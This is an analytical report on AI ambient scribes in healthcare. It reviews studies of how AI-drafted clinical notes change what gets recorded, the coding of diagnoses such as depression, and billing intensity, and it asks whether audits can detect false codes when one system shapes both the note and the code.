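NHS England presents scribes as a chance to "address poor data quality and automate coding" in *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. In its more detailed guidance, it calls integration with the patient record "an essential requirement", partly because copying and pasting introduces errors and partly because integration supplies structured, searchable data for audit. It also advises buyers to specify support for standards such as SNOMED CT and FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data. However, little more than half of the scribe users whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed had one that was integrated with the patient record.

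The requirements on coding are looser. The guidance lists linking terms to clinical codes among scribes' possible functions, and suggests that buyers ask whether users can review the codes. Users must approve all output, and organisations should audit their clinical documentation and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. NHS England tells buyers to define measures of accuracy, reliability and uptime, but not of coding completeness, so a practice could follow this advice and never find out that its GPs had stopped using the code for fatigue. In October 2025, NHS England invited vendors to join a national register of suppliers. Its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, listed "suggested structured coding" among the functions that products "may include".

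In July 2026, NHS England and the UK medicines regulator clarified the rules in a letter to NHS organisations (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*). They said organisations should buy scribes that can connect to their record system, whatever the product's regulatory status. Some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review don't count as medical devices, but products intended to take clinical actions automatically do. Vendors therefore have some reason to leave the final choice of code to the clinician, which makes it more important that clinicians review codes well even when rushed. National help with adoption will begin in hospital outpatient clinics and reach other settings later, although it is GPs who usually pick their own codes.

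## What changes in the record when AI writes the note?

Notes drafted by an AI scribe are usually longer than notes a clinician types. They seem to include more of what people said in the consultation and less of what the clinician saw or measured. The effect on the codes is much less certain, because researchers have mostly compared the text of the notes.

They count items, which are facts a reader can find in a note, such as a temperature or a referral. Items are separate from the codes entered in fields. A blood pressure written in a sentence adds an item but no coded value, and a GP can pick the code for type 2 diabetes and write almost nothing beside it. A change in items is therefore only a clue to how the codes may be changing.

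### Twelve Dutch GPs

*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 GPs and trainee GPs in the Netherlands who had never used a scribe. An observer watched each of them for about two days before they got the scribe and two days afterwards, covering 264 consultations without it and 271 with it. The software drafted a note in the four parts that GPs commonly use: the patient's account, the examination, the assessment and the plan. The GPs then corrected the draft, and ten of the 12 had to paste it into the record themselves.

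The GPs spent 43 seconds less on documentation per consultation, and most parts of the note grew. The patient's account was 15% longer, the assessment 19% and the plan 57%. The examination part was 13% shorter, although that difference could be due to chance.

One researcher counted the relevant clinical items in each note and sorted them into five groups to find out whether the longer notes also held more information. Two of the group names are easy to misread, because "symptoms" mostly means examination findings and "signs" means details of the complaint.

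| Name in the study | What it covered | Items with the scribe, relative to before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Site, onset, character and time course of the complaint | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.22) |
| Context | Self-care, risk behaviour, family history | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.18) |
| Symptoms and measurements | Physical examination, pulse, temperature | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.92) |
| Diagnosis | Diagnoses, including possible ones | 0.97 (0.84 to 1.14) |
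| Plan | Prescriptions, referrals, advice on when to come back | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29) |

When van Linschoten and colleagues write that the notes contained fewer symptoms, they therefore mean a fifth fewer examination findings and measurements. But the notes contained more details about what was bothering the patient.

Almost all the GPs said that the scribe summarised the examination badly and that they had to type that part themselves. The software missed findings because the GPs hadn't described them aloud in enough detail. But the count fell even after the GPs added to the notes. Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest that GPs put less effort into the missing part when the rest of the note is already written. If so, asking clinicians to review the draft is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Integration didn't solve the problem, since GPs with the integrated version complained that it couldn't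 transfer measurements to the vital signs fields.

American doctors have made similar complaints. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some praised how completely the scribe captured the visit, while others found parts of the history or examination missing.

The Dutch count has several weaknesses. The researcher who made it knew which notes came from the scribe, and nobody checked the notes against what had happened in the consultation. The GPs were volunteers with good computer skills. A missing item may not always matter, since a GP might leave out a normal pulse without harm.

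Van Linschoten and colleagues also collected the ICPC codes attached to each consultation, but used them only to adjust for differences in why patients came. They didn't report whether the number of codes changed. General and unspecified complaints were 4.6 percentage points less common with the scribe than before it. If these categories come from the ICPC codes, as seems likely, either different patients came in or the GPs coded similar problems more specifically, and the published results don't show which.

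### Depression codes in Massachusetts

The closest thing to controlled evidence on codes is a study of depression, *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2025). It compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two large health systems in Massachusetts. A quarter came from visits with an AI scribe. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and unscribed visits from the year before. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses of depression.

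The language model GPT-4o rated the symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10 in six broad areas. The AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. In the area that includes low mood and anxiety, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.57 for unscribed notes from the same period. The patients themselves were about equally depressed, judging by the PHQ-9, a questionnaire they had all filled in.

AI-scribed notes were 72% longer than unscribed ones, which gave GPT-4o more to find. But notes by human scribes were even longer and scored lower, at 1.79, so length can't fully explain the AI-scribed notes' higher score. GPT-4o may also respond differently to text written by another language model.

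The published version, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), reports that clinicians were less likely to act on psychiatric symptoms in AI-scribed visits. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95) compared with unscribed visits in the same period. For human scribes it was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11), which is close to no difference. Acting on symptoms meant any of three things: a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral. The preprint gives figures for each, from which these percentages follow:

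| Share of visits or patients | AI scribe | No scribe, same period | Human scribe | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression code (ICD-10) at the visit | 8.8% | 11.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Antidepressant prescribed | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Referral to mental health care | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Depression code in the previous two years | 17.1% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

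The difference in "management" is almost entirely in the diagnosis code, although the word suggests treatment. Compared with unscribed visits in the same period, the AI group had 157 fewer visits with a depression code and 147 fewer with at least one of a code, a referral or a prescription. Referrals were equally common, and the small gap in prescriptions could be due to chance. The result may therefore reflect doctors not coding depression more than doctors ignoring it.

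The last row of the table weakens that reading because it shows that, despite the matching, fewer patients in the AI group already had a depression code from the previous two years. If codes at the visit had been lower only in proportion to that history, the AI group would have had about 526 visits with a code, but it had 447. On this rough calculation, the difference in history accounts for about half of the gap, and the scribe might account for some or all of the rest. The clinicians who took up scribes may also have coded depression less often to begin with.

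Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active in general, much as pilots lost some skill after autopilot arrived. Doctors with human scribes also stop typing, yet their visits kept their depression codes. Perhaps human scribes list the diagnoses for the doctor or ask about a missing one. This is a guess, since the study doesn't record what the scribes did, but it would be worth checking.

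### Do the two studies disagree?

Both the Dutch and the American notes gained detail about the patient's complaints, which patients and doctors talk about. The Dutch notes lost detail about the examination, which doctors often carry out in silence. The American study had no comparable measure. The Dutch label for symptoms seems to cover examination findings. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the Dutch notes losing symptoms and the American notes gaining them.

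The results on plans also seem to conflict, but the two teams measured different parts of the record. The Dutch researcher counted plans that the GP had described in the note and found 18% more items about the plan. Castro and colleagues counted codes, prescriptions and referrals that a computer could find, and found less documented management in American visits. A clinician who describes a diagnosis clearly in the note but doesn't pick the code would produce both results. Neither team has shown this happening in a single record.

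The settings also differ. Dutch patients mostly came with one complaint to a 15-minute appointment, while an American annual check-up covers many topics, and depression may come up only because of a questionnaire. The Dutch study compared the same doctors before and after, which removes differences in personal habit, while the American study compared different doctors but had many more visits. The Dutch figure for diagnoses looks reassuring but is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 16% loss to a 14% gain. A 16% loss in the codes would be enough to distort a disease rate.

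### Drafts made from the same recordings

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that software and people wrote from the same recordings, so differences between patients or doctors could not explain differences between the notes. HealthDay (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers wrote up five staged primary care visits, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The raters judged ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, for a maximum of 50 points.

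The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. Of the ten qualities, thoroughness differed most, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale.

Parts of the test were hard for the software. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes performed worst with the noise and the masks. The human note-takers worked from the same recordings, but they may have taken more care than a GP writing notes between patients. Nobody edited the AI notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) recommends treating such notes as drafts that need review.

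A thoroughness score also doesn't show an epidemiologist what is missing. That requires a list of errors, which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compiled for three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through the products, including 57 recorded UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and obtained 565 notes. A language model searched each note for errors and kept 5,898 suspected ones that seemed important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, including some duplicates. At least one finding appeared in 31.3% of all notes and in 43.4% of notes from the UK consultations.

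Several of the errors would matter to anyone who codes from the note:

- One product often left out the diagnosis. In 22 of its 141 consultations, at least one of its two notes lacked a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. A patient heard that her symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, for example, and the note gave the advice that followed from this but no diagnosis.
- The other two products sometimes invented examinations. In ten consultations where no examination had taken place, their notes presented the patient's account as examination findings.
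- One scribe listed a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, and changed it to an impossible 13.7°C.
- A patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, and the note gave 7.0%.

The missing diagnoses seem at odds with the Dutch study, where the number of diagnoses hardly changed. This may be because the Dutch GPs used another product and had corrected their notes before the researcher counted the items. A GP correcting a note is more likely to notice a missing diagnosis than a missing pulse reading.

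The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the checking is. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had one of the models review the suspected errors again, keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 rejected suspicions they saw to be genuine errors, so the strict count may well be too low. Alternatively, clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

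The strict method is particularly likely to undercount omissions. A wrong dose is easy to prove, but whether a symptom belonged in the note is a matter of judgement. The models upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 they rejected, ten were ruled out because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Rejecting those ten is reasonable if a doctor will read the whole note, but less so if a program reads only the "Assessment" section.

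Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. They cite a vendor's study in which reviewers reported invented content in 31% of the AI notes and also in 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

### What clinicians change before they sign

How many of these errors stay in the record depends on editing, which varies a great deal. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives examples of errors from the 2024 California pilot, where the omission rate was 18%. One of the more serious omissions was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The physicians caught these errors because checking for them was part of the pilot.

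In everyday use, physicians may have checked the drafts less closely. Among the 960 notes with editing data from the vendor, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. Individual averages ranged from 2% to 69%. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that clinicians at an Australian hospital service accepted 58% of the drafts without changes. Some unedited drafts may not have needed changes, so these figures don't measure how many errors got through.

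Editing might still help coding if clinicians replaced everyday words with standard terms, because a coder or a program can match "hypertension" to a code more reliably than a phrase like "her pressure's been up". *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such replacements by comparing 71,173 sections of AI drafts, from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine, with the final versions that clinicians approved. A replacement counted if an everyday term disappeared from a section and the clinical term paired with it in a dictionary appeared there for the first time.

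Clinicians made at least one such replacement in only 5.8% of the sections. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in ten sections. Some of the most common replacements, such as "treatment" for "therapy", would not affect coding. Clinicians mostly cut text, and the frequency of everyday terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final note, while that of clinical terms fell by 29.1%.

The number of different clinical terms across all the notes fell by just 2.2%, so much of what clinicians cut was probably repetition. The method misses some useful edits. For example, deleting "high blood pressure" didn't count as a replacement if the standard term, "hypertension", was already elsewhere in the section. Cho and colleagues compared drafts only with their edited versions, so their figures can't show whether either version contains more standard terms than a note the same doctor would have typed.

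In Spain, an AI scribe fills in the parts of a consultation form directly, which brings the evidence a little closer to coded data. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.3 million uses of it in a private hospital network, comparing what the scribe put in each part of the form with what the clinician finally approved. Where the clinician had to choose from a list, a different choice scored zero. For text, the score reflected how similar the two versions were in meaning. Average monthly agreement stayed between 87% and 89%.

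An accurate scribe would produce high agreement, but so would clinicians who approve whatever they see. If the scribe misses a symptom and the clinician doesn't add it, the two versions still agree. The score therefore can't measure completeness, which would require knowing what the patient actually had.

### Has anyone counted the codes?

No published study with a sound control group appears to have compared the completeness of SNOMED CT, ICD-10 or ICPC coding before and after clinicians adopted an AI scribe. Dixon and Seeley cite interviews by Bundy and colleagues as evidence of more coding, but the interviews don't provide this comparison. The physicians interviewed said the scribe sometimes recorded that a patient "did" something when the patient had said "did not", an error that could make coding worse.

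Castro and colleagues did count codes and use comparison groups, but they studied only one condition and didn't measure how complete the coding was. Their data could probably provide a rough measure. About 250 patients in each group had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, which suggests at least moderate depression. The share of these patients who got a depression code would be more informative than the share of all patients who did, although a questionnaire score isn't a diagnosis and some doctors would have good reason to wait before making one.

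*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes the first phase of a Wisconsin health system's introduction of an AI scribe, which covered 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits in 2024. A change to the note template cut the accuracy of ICD-10 documentation from 79% to 35%, and accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained the users. These figures measure accuracy rather than completeness, and the template caused the problem, not the language model. But the episode shows that a small software change can have a large effect on coded data, and the team noticed only because it was monitoring the codes.

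MiADE isn't a scribe, but its evaluation illustrates why a control group matters. University College London Hospitals developed the tool, which reads a clinician's typed note and suggests SNOMED CT codes when the clinician saves it. In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026) counted coded diagnoses in 12,309 outpatient visits before and after the tool's introduction. After adjusting for time and for differences between clinicians, they estimated that clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per visit after its introduction.

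Only 14 of the 40 outpatient clinicians in the study used MiADE. Their average rose 28%, from 0.81 to 1.03 coded diagnoses per visit. Among the 26 who had access but didn't use it, the average rose 37%, from 0.59 to 0.81. Something other than MiADE's suggestions must have raised the non-users' average, and it may have raised the users' average too, since users entered only 12% of their codes through the tool.

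The share of visits with at least one coded diagnosis rose from 49.6% to 54.0% among MiADE users and stayed at about 40% among non-users, so the tool may have prompted some clinicians to code visits they would otherwise have left uncoded. But looking only at the total before and after would have greatly overstated the tool's effect, and a before-and-after study of an AI scribe could go wrong in the same way.

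McErlean and colleagues also tried to measure completeness on the hospital wards, by checking whether the diagnoses in each patient's ICD-10 billing codes appeared on the coded problem list. They found no improvement. Billing codes are an imperfect standard, but comparing them with the problem list can show which diagnoses the list is missing. Researchers could check general practice records in the same way, using laboratory results or hospital records.

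Clinicians at first accepted 22% of MiADE's suggestions. Acceptance rose to 77% after the team stopped the tool from suggesting symptoms and limited it to paragraphs with a suitable heading. This made the tool more pleasant to use, but it no longer helped with symptoms, which GPs already code least. A scribe vendor that judges its coding feature by how often clinicians accept the suggestions would have reason to do the same.

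Randomised trials of AI scribes exist, but they weren't designed to test how scribes change the record. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one in which researchers in Los Angeles assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The main outcome was time spent writing notes, and HealthDay (2025) lists surveys on burnout and the working environment among the others. UCSF reports that researchers in San Francisco found 5.8% more billed work among physicians who adopted a scribe, but a rise in billing doesn't show whether fatigue or depression is still coded. *Use of ambient AI scribe in physicians' clinical documentation*, a protocol for a systematic review, includes the completeness of notes among its outcomes, but the review will be limited to what other studies have measured.

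Going back to the Los Angeles trial may be the quickest way to get better evidence. According to Fox and colleagues, it covered 48,349 visits in the two scribe groups alone, and the diagnosis codes from those visits should still be in the record system. Because the trial assigned scribes to physicians at random, differences in coding habits would tend to even out between the groups. Researchers could first count the codes per visit, then check a sample against laboratory results and questionnaires to find conditions that had gone uncoded.

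## Do AI tools add codes, and can auditors trust them?

Where codes bring payment, AI documentation tends to go with higher coding intensity, meaning more billing codes and more severe ones for a given amount of care. AI-written notes can also erode other parts of the coded data at the same time. For example, a clinic can bill more for each visit while its doctors code depression less often, because the visit level and the diagnosis are separate codes. It is much harder to find out whether the extra codes are accurate than to detect the increase.

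### How a fuller note raises the bill

The billing codes for American office visits set the level of the visit, from 99211 to 99215 for established patients and from 99202 to 99205 for new ones. Since January 2021, the level has depended on either the time the doctor spends on the visit or the complexity of the doctor's decisions. Complexity depends on the problems the doctor deals with, the information they review and the risks of the treatment.

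Suppose an American patient comes in about a sore knee. Before she leaves, the doctor also checks on her diabetes and high blood pressure, both stable, and renews the prescriptions. If the doctor types a note about the knee alone, it will typically support level three. An AI scribe that recorded the whole conversation writes up all three problems, and that note supports level four. The patient got the same care either way. Allison Oakes, the research chief at the analytics company Trilliant Health, gives the example of a $100 visit that becomes a $130 visit in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*

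Level four is correct for this visit, and the typed note made the visit look simpler than it was. But if the doctor had only asked in passing whether the diabetes was all right, a tidy paragraph about it could make it look as though the doctor had treated it.

Diagnosis codes can also increase payments to hospitals and health plans. American insurers often pay a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia in a woman who came in to give birth, can move the admission into a better-paid group. In Medicare Advantage, where private plans cover people on the federal programme, the government pays a plan more for members with more serious diagnoses. *Policy brief* points out that doctors share in that money only if their contract with the plan provides for it.

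*Policy brief* cites two reports of rising diagnosis counts. At Texas Oncology, a group of cancer clinics, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an AI scribe. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count towards Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14% per visit and billed work by 11%, according to the website of its scribe vendor, Abridge. Riverside told Healthcare Brew (*The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*) that scribes hadn't led to more visits, so its doctors must have provided more services per visit or billed more for the same ones.

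### Higher levels for office visits

The best evidence on visits comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, a period in which 698 of the physicians got access to a scribe. It compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among physicians without a scribe over the same weeks, so lasting differences between doctors couldn't distort the result.

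They measured billed work in relative value units, the points that American payers attach to each service. The percentages below come from UCSF.

| Outcome | Change with a scribe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Billed work per week | +1.81 units (0.86 to 2.75), or 5.8% |
| Visits per week | +0.80 (0.05 to 1.56), or 2.8% |
| Billed work per visit | +0.04 units (0.02 to 0.07) |
| Share of claims that insurers denied | No difference |

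Roughly half of the 5.8% increase therefore came from seeing more patients. The rest came from billing more per visit, and only this part could reflect a change in coding. It is small, at 0.04 units per visit. Holmgren and colleagues value the weekly increase at $3,044 per physician per year at Medicare prices, which makes 0.04 units worth about $1.30. If billing a visit one level higher adds $30, as in Oakes's example, $1.30 per visit is equivalent to billing about one visit in 23 one level higher.

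The study counted physicians as adopters once they had access to the scribe, so the effect on visits where they used it may be larger. But physicians chose whether to adopt, and some may have signed up just as they were planning to do more work, which would inflate the estimate. Billing by adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

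Vendors' figures are much higher. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a hospital group where level-four visits by established patients rose by 7% and level-five visits by 5% after it introduced Suki's AI scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month, about four times the estimate from San Francisco. These figures come from a report that Suki distributes. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which could explain part of the gap.

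The finding on denials is weak evidence that the codes are accurate, because insurers often decide whether to pay a claim without reading the note, so a false code can get through as easily as a true one. The study also ended before some large insurers began to challenge high-level visits more aggressively. Two Stanford researchers still concluded, in an editorial quoted in Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, that scribes can increase productivity "without compromising billing integrity". Holmgren and colleagues are more careful, and call for research into whether the extra billing reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding, which means billing for more than the visit justifies.

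Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports a larger shift. It covers six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. The table gives the share of visits each system billed at level four or five.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
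|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

These figures are weak evidence about how scribes affect coding. The analysis had no comparison group, and the claims don't show which visits a scribe recorded. Much of the period came before scribes were common, and Oakes told Healthcare Innovation that the six systems didn't all adopt them at the same time. Coding levels were also rising elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the level-four code for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023.

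The billing rules also changed midway through the period. Before 2021, doctors had to document enough of the history and examination to justify the level they billed. The new rules put less weight on both, so doctors could more easily bill a high level for a visit with difficult decisions but a short examination.

The rule change can't easily explain the whole rise, because levels kept rising after it. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits at the top two levels rose in every broad group of diagnoses. It rose from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental and behavioural disorders, but only from 33.1% to 35.0% for ear diseases. However, doctors may have needed a few years to get used to the new rules, and the pandemic was still affecting who came to the clinic in 2021.

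### Extra diagnoses in hospital

The most striking evidence of codes without matching care concerns anaemia after childbirth. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. They work with Blue Health Intelligence, the insurers' data analytics partner. They checked whether blood transfusions had increased along with use of the code for acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding.

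They divided hospitals by how fast the share of maternity admissions with this code had grown:

| Share of maternity admissions | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions at the fast-growing hospitals rose by half, though from a very low level, while use of the anaemia code tripled. Wennberg and colleagues nevertheless describe transfusions there as relatively flat. They estimate the extra cost of the code at $22 million over the whole study.

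The fast-growing hospitals also started with half as many anaemia codes as the others. About half of the rise in their codes brought them level with their peers and may have corrected earlier undercoding. The rest took them well above that level and is harder to justify.

Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in clinical documentation, objects to the transfusion test in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. The official coding rules let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, treatment, extra monitoring or a longer stay. They don't require a transfusion, and doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract. She adds that safety measures from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, may have made staff more aware of such bleeding and so more likely to report it. But she concedes that some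 consulting companies have stretched the definition and that some hospitals may report the anaemia too often.

One insurer looked beyond claims data and audited maternity records at a hospital system where the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the anaemia. This is the most direct evidence that many added codes were false, but it comes from an extreme case. The insurer also stood to save money, and it didn't publish the criteria or the number of records.

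Even if this audit is right, the hospitals could have found more of the true cases while adding many more false ones. If just under a fifth of the codes were valid in the later year, up to 4.7% of admissions had a justified code, compared with 2.9% that had any code at the start.

In September 2026 the insurers' association published a broader analysis, estimating that rising complexity codes cost $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Secondary diagnoses accounted for about 70% of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association thinks such diagnoses suit AI because a single laboratory value may be enough to suggest one. Software could find low haemoglobin in a blood test without recording any conversation, so this evidence is less relevant to scribes than to programs that search the whole record for billable diagnoses.

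### Is AI the cause?

None of the insurers' analyses show which hospitals used AI for which admissions. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, and list press releases in which hospitals announced scribes or coding software. Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that codes had jumped at some facilities and not others, and that nothing obvious about the patients' health explained the difference. This suggests that those hospitals changed how they coded, but a new consultant or training course could have the same effect as new software.

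Coding intensity was also rising long before language models. Wennberg and colleagues cite a federal finding that Medicare hospital bills moved towards more severe categories between 2014 and 2019, when people did most of the coding. AI could speed up this rise, and anyone who compared only the first and last years would then attribute all of it to AI.

Vendors argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). This is plausible. *Policy brief* describes busy clinicians leaving out longstanding conditions and understating how complex their decisions were, and Oakes says some doctors bill low because they fear prosecution for fraud. Even Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the insurers' association, said there "may be an element of correct coding", though she thought upcoding more likely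 (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

If several health systems buy the same product and its settings favour higher codes, bills can rise at all of them without anyone agreeing to cheat. This undermines Trilliant's argument that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy between software makers or between doctors at unrelated health systems. Oakes herself told TechTarget that the outcome depends on how the tools are tuned.

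Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher codes to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules and simpler cases moving out of hospital. It adds that doctors remain legally responsible for their codes whether or not they use a scribe.

Hospitals' case-mix index rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024, which the association cites as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals calculate the index from their patients' payment groups, which depend on diagnosis codes, so it would also have risen if hospitals had coded more intensively while their patients stayed the same. Ageing is also a poor explanation for a sudden jump in anaemia among new mothers at some hospitals.

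A better argument is that simpler cases have moved from hospitals to outpatient clinics. If the healthiest hospital patients become outpatients, the remaining hospital patients are sicker on average. The average outpatient may be sicker too, if the newcomers are in worse health than the clinic's existing patients. Codes could then rise in both places without any change in how doctors coded. But this can't explain much of the rise in maternity wards, since nearly all American births still take place in hospital.

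Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Insurers pay less if they can show that codes are inflated, while hospitals and scribe vendors earn more if insurers accept the codes. Trilliant sells mainly to hospitals and health systems. Holmgren and colleagues have a less direct interest, although their university bills for the visits they studied.

Investors, insurers and providers seem to agree more in private than their publications suggest. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Trang (2026) that all three groups had accepted at a closed meeting that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Their agreement supports the idea that scribes contribute to the rise, but it doesn't settle whether the codes are false, since a hospital executive can accept that codes have gone up and still believe they are all correct.

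Scribes probably raise billing per visit a little, but the evidence is much weaker on how much AI explains the larger increases in the insurers' claims. A nationwide study of scribes and spending at the University of Minnesota, due to finish in December 2026, may help.

### When one system shapes both the note and the code

A billing auditor picks a sample of claims, reads the note for each, decides which codes it supports and compares them with the codes on the bill. If a doctor billed level four and the note supports level three, the insurer can ask for the difference back. This procedure tests whether the note supports the code, but doesn't directly test whether the code accurately describes the patient.

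| | The patient has diabetes | The patient doesn't have diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| The note supports the code | The doctor treats her diabetes and the note describes it. The code passes. | She says her sister suspects diabetes, and the note lists it as a diagnosis. The code passes. |
| The note doesn't support the code | The doctor treats her diabetes, but the note covers only her knee. The code fails. | Someone picks the diabetes code by mistake, and the note doesn't mention diabetes. The code fails. |

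An audit that checks codes against notes will catch most false codes as long as few of them have a note to support them. When doctors typed their own notes, a false code often lacked support because somebody had clicked on the wrong term or billed too high a level without writing anything to justify it. A dishonest doctor could write a false note to match the code, but that took effort and left evidence of intent.

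If one AI system drafts the note and then suggests codes from it, a single mistake can make both wrong. For example, the system might mistake a patient's remark about a sister's diabetes for the patient's own diagnosis, write it in the note and suggest the code for it. An auditor who checks the code against the note will find that they match. The doctor could catch the mistake before approving them, but a busy doctor may only glance at both.

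Suppose ten in every hundred codes are false. If the notes fail to support eight of those ten, an audit reports an error rate of 8%. If AI-written notes support eight of the ten, the audit reports 2%, although the codes are no more accurate. Better audit results therefore don't prove that a hospital's codes have improved. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here has measured how often an AI-written note supports a false code.

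The same change also helps honest doctors. When an AI scribe documents diabetes that the doctor treated but would not have written up, a correct code that would have failed an audit now passes. An auditor who has only the note and the bill can't distinguish this from a false code supported by a false paragraph. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyses online discussions in which many clinicians valued AI notes for capturing the wording that payers and compliance rules require.

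Auditors therefore need evidence other than the scribe's notes. *Policy brief* recommends checking a random sample of signed notes against the audio. Trilliant thinks scribes could make audits easier because they create a digital record of every visit, though this depends on whether anyone keeps the recordings. A recording would expose the mistake about the sister, but it couldn't show whether a patient who reported a diagnosis was right about it.

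Laboratory results, prescriptions and procedures are better evidence for checking codes than the wording of the notes. The transfusion test was crude, but it compared the code with the patient's treatment rather than with a written description of her condition. Such evidence can't settle every dispute, however. Even when a haemoglobin result is low, doctors may disagree about whether a small drop after childbirth deserves a diagnosis.

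Audited codes can also mislead epidemiologists. A payment audit can confirm that a hospital had grounds to bill for anaemia, but if hospitals start coding milder cases, the recorded rate of anaemia will rise even if every bill passes the audit.

### What insurers and regulators have done

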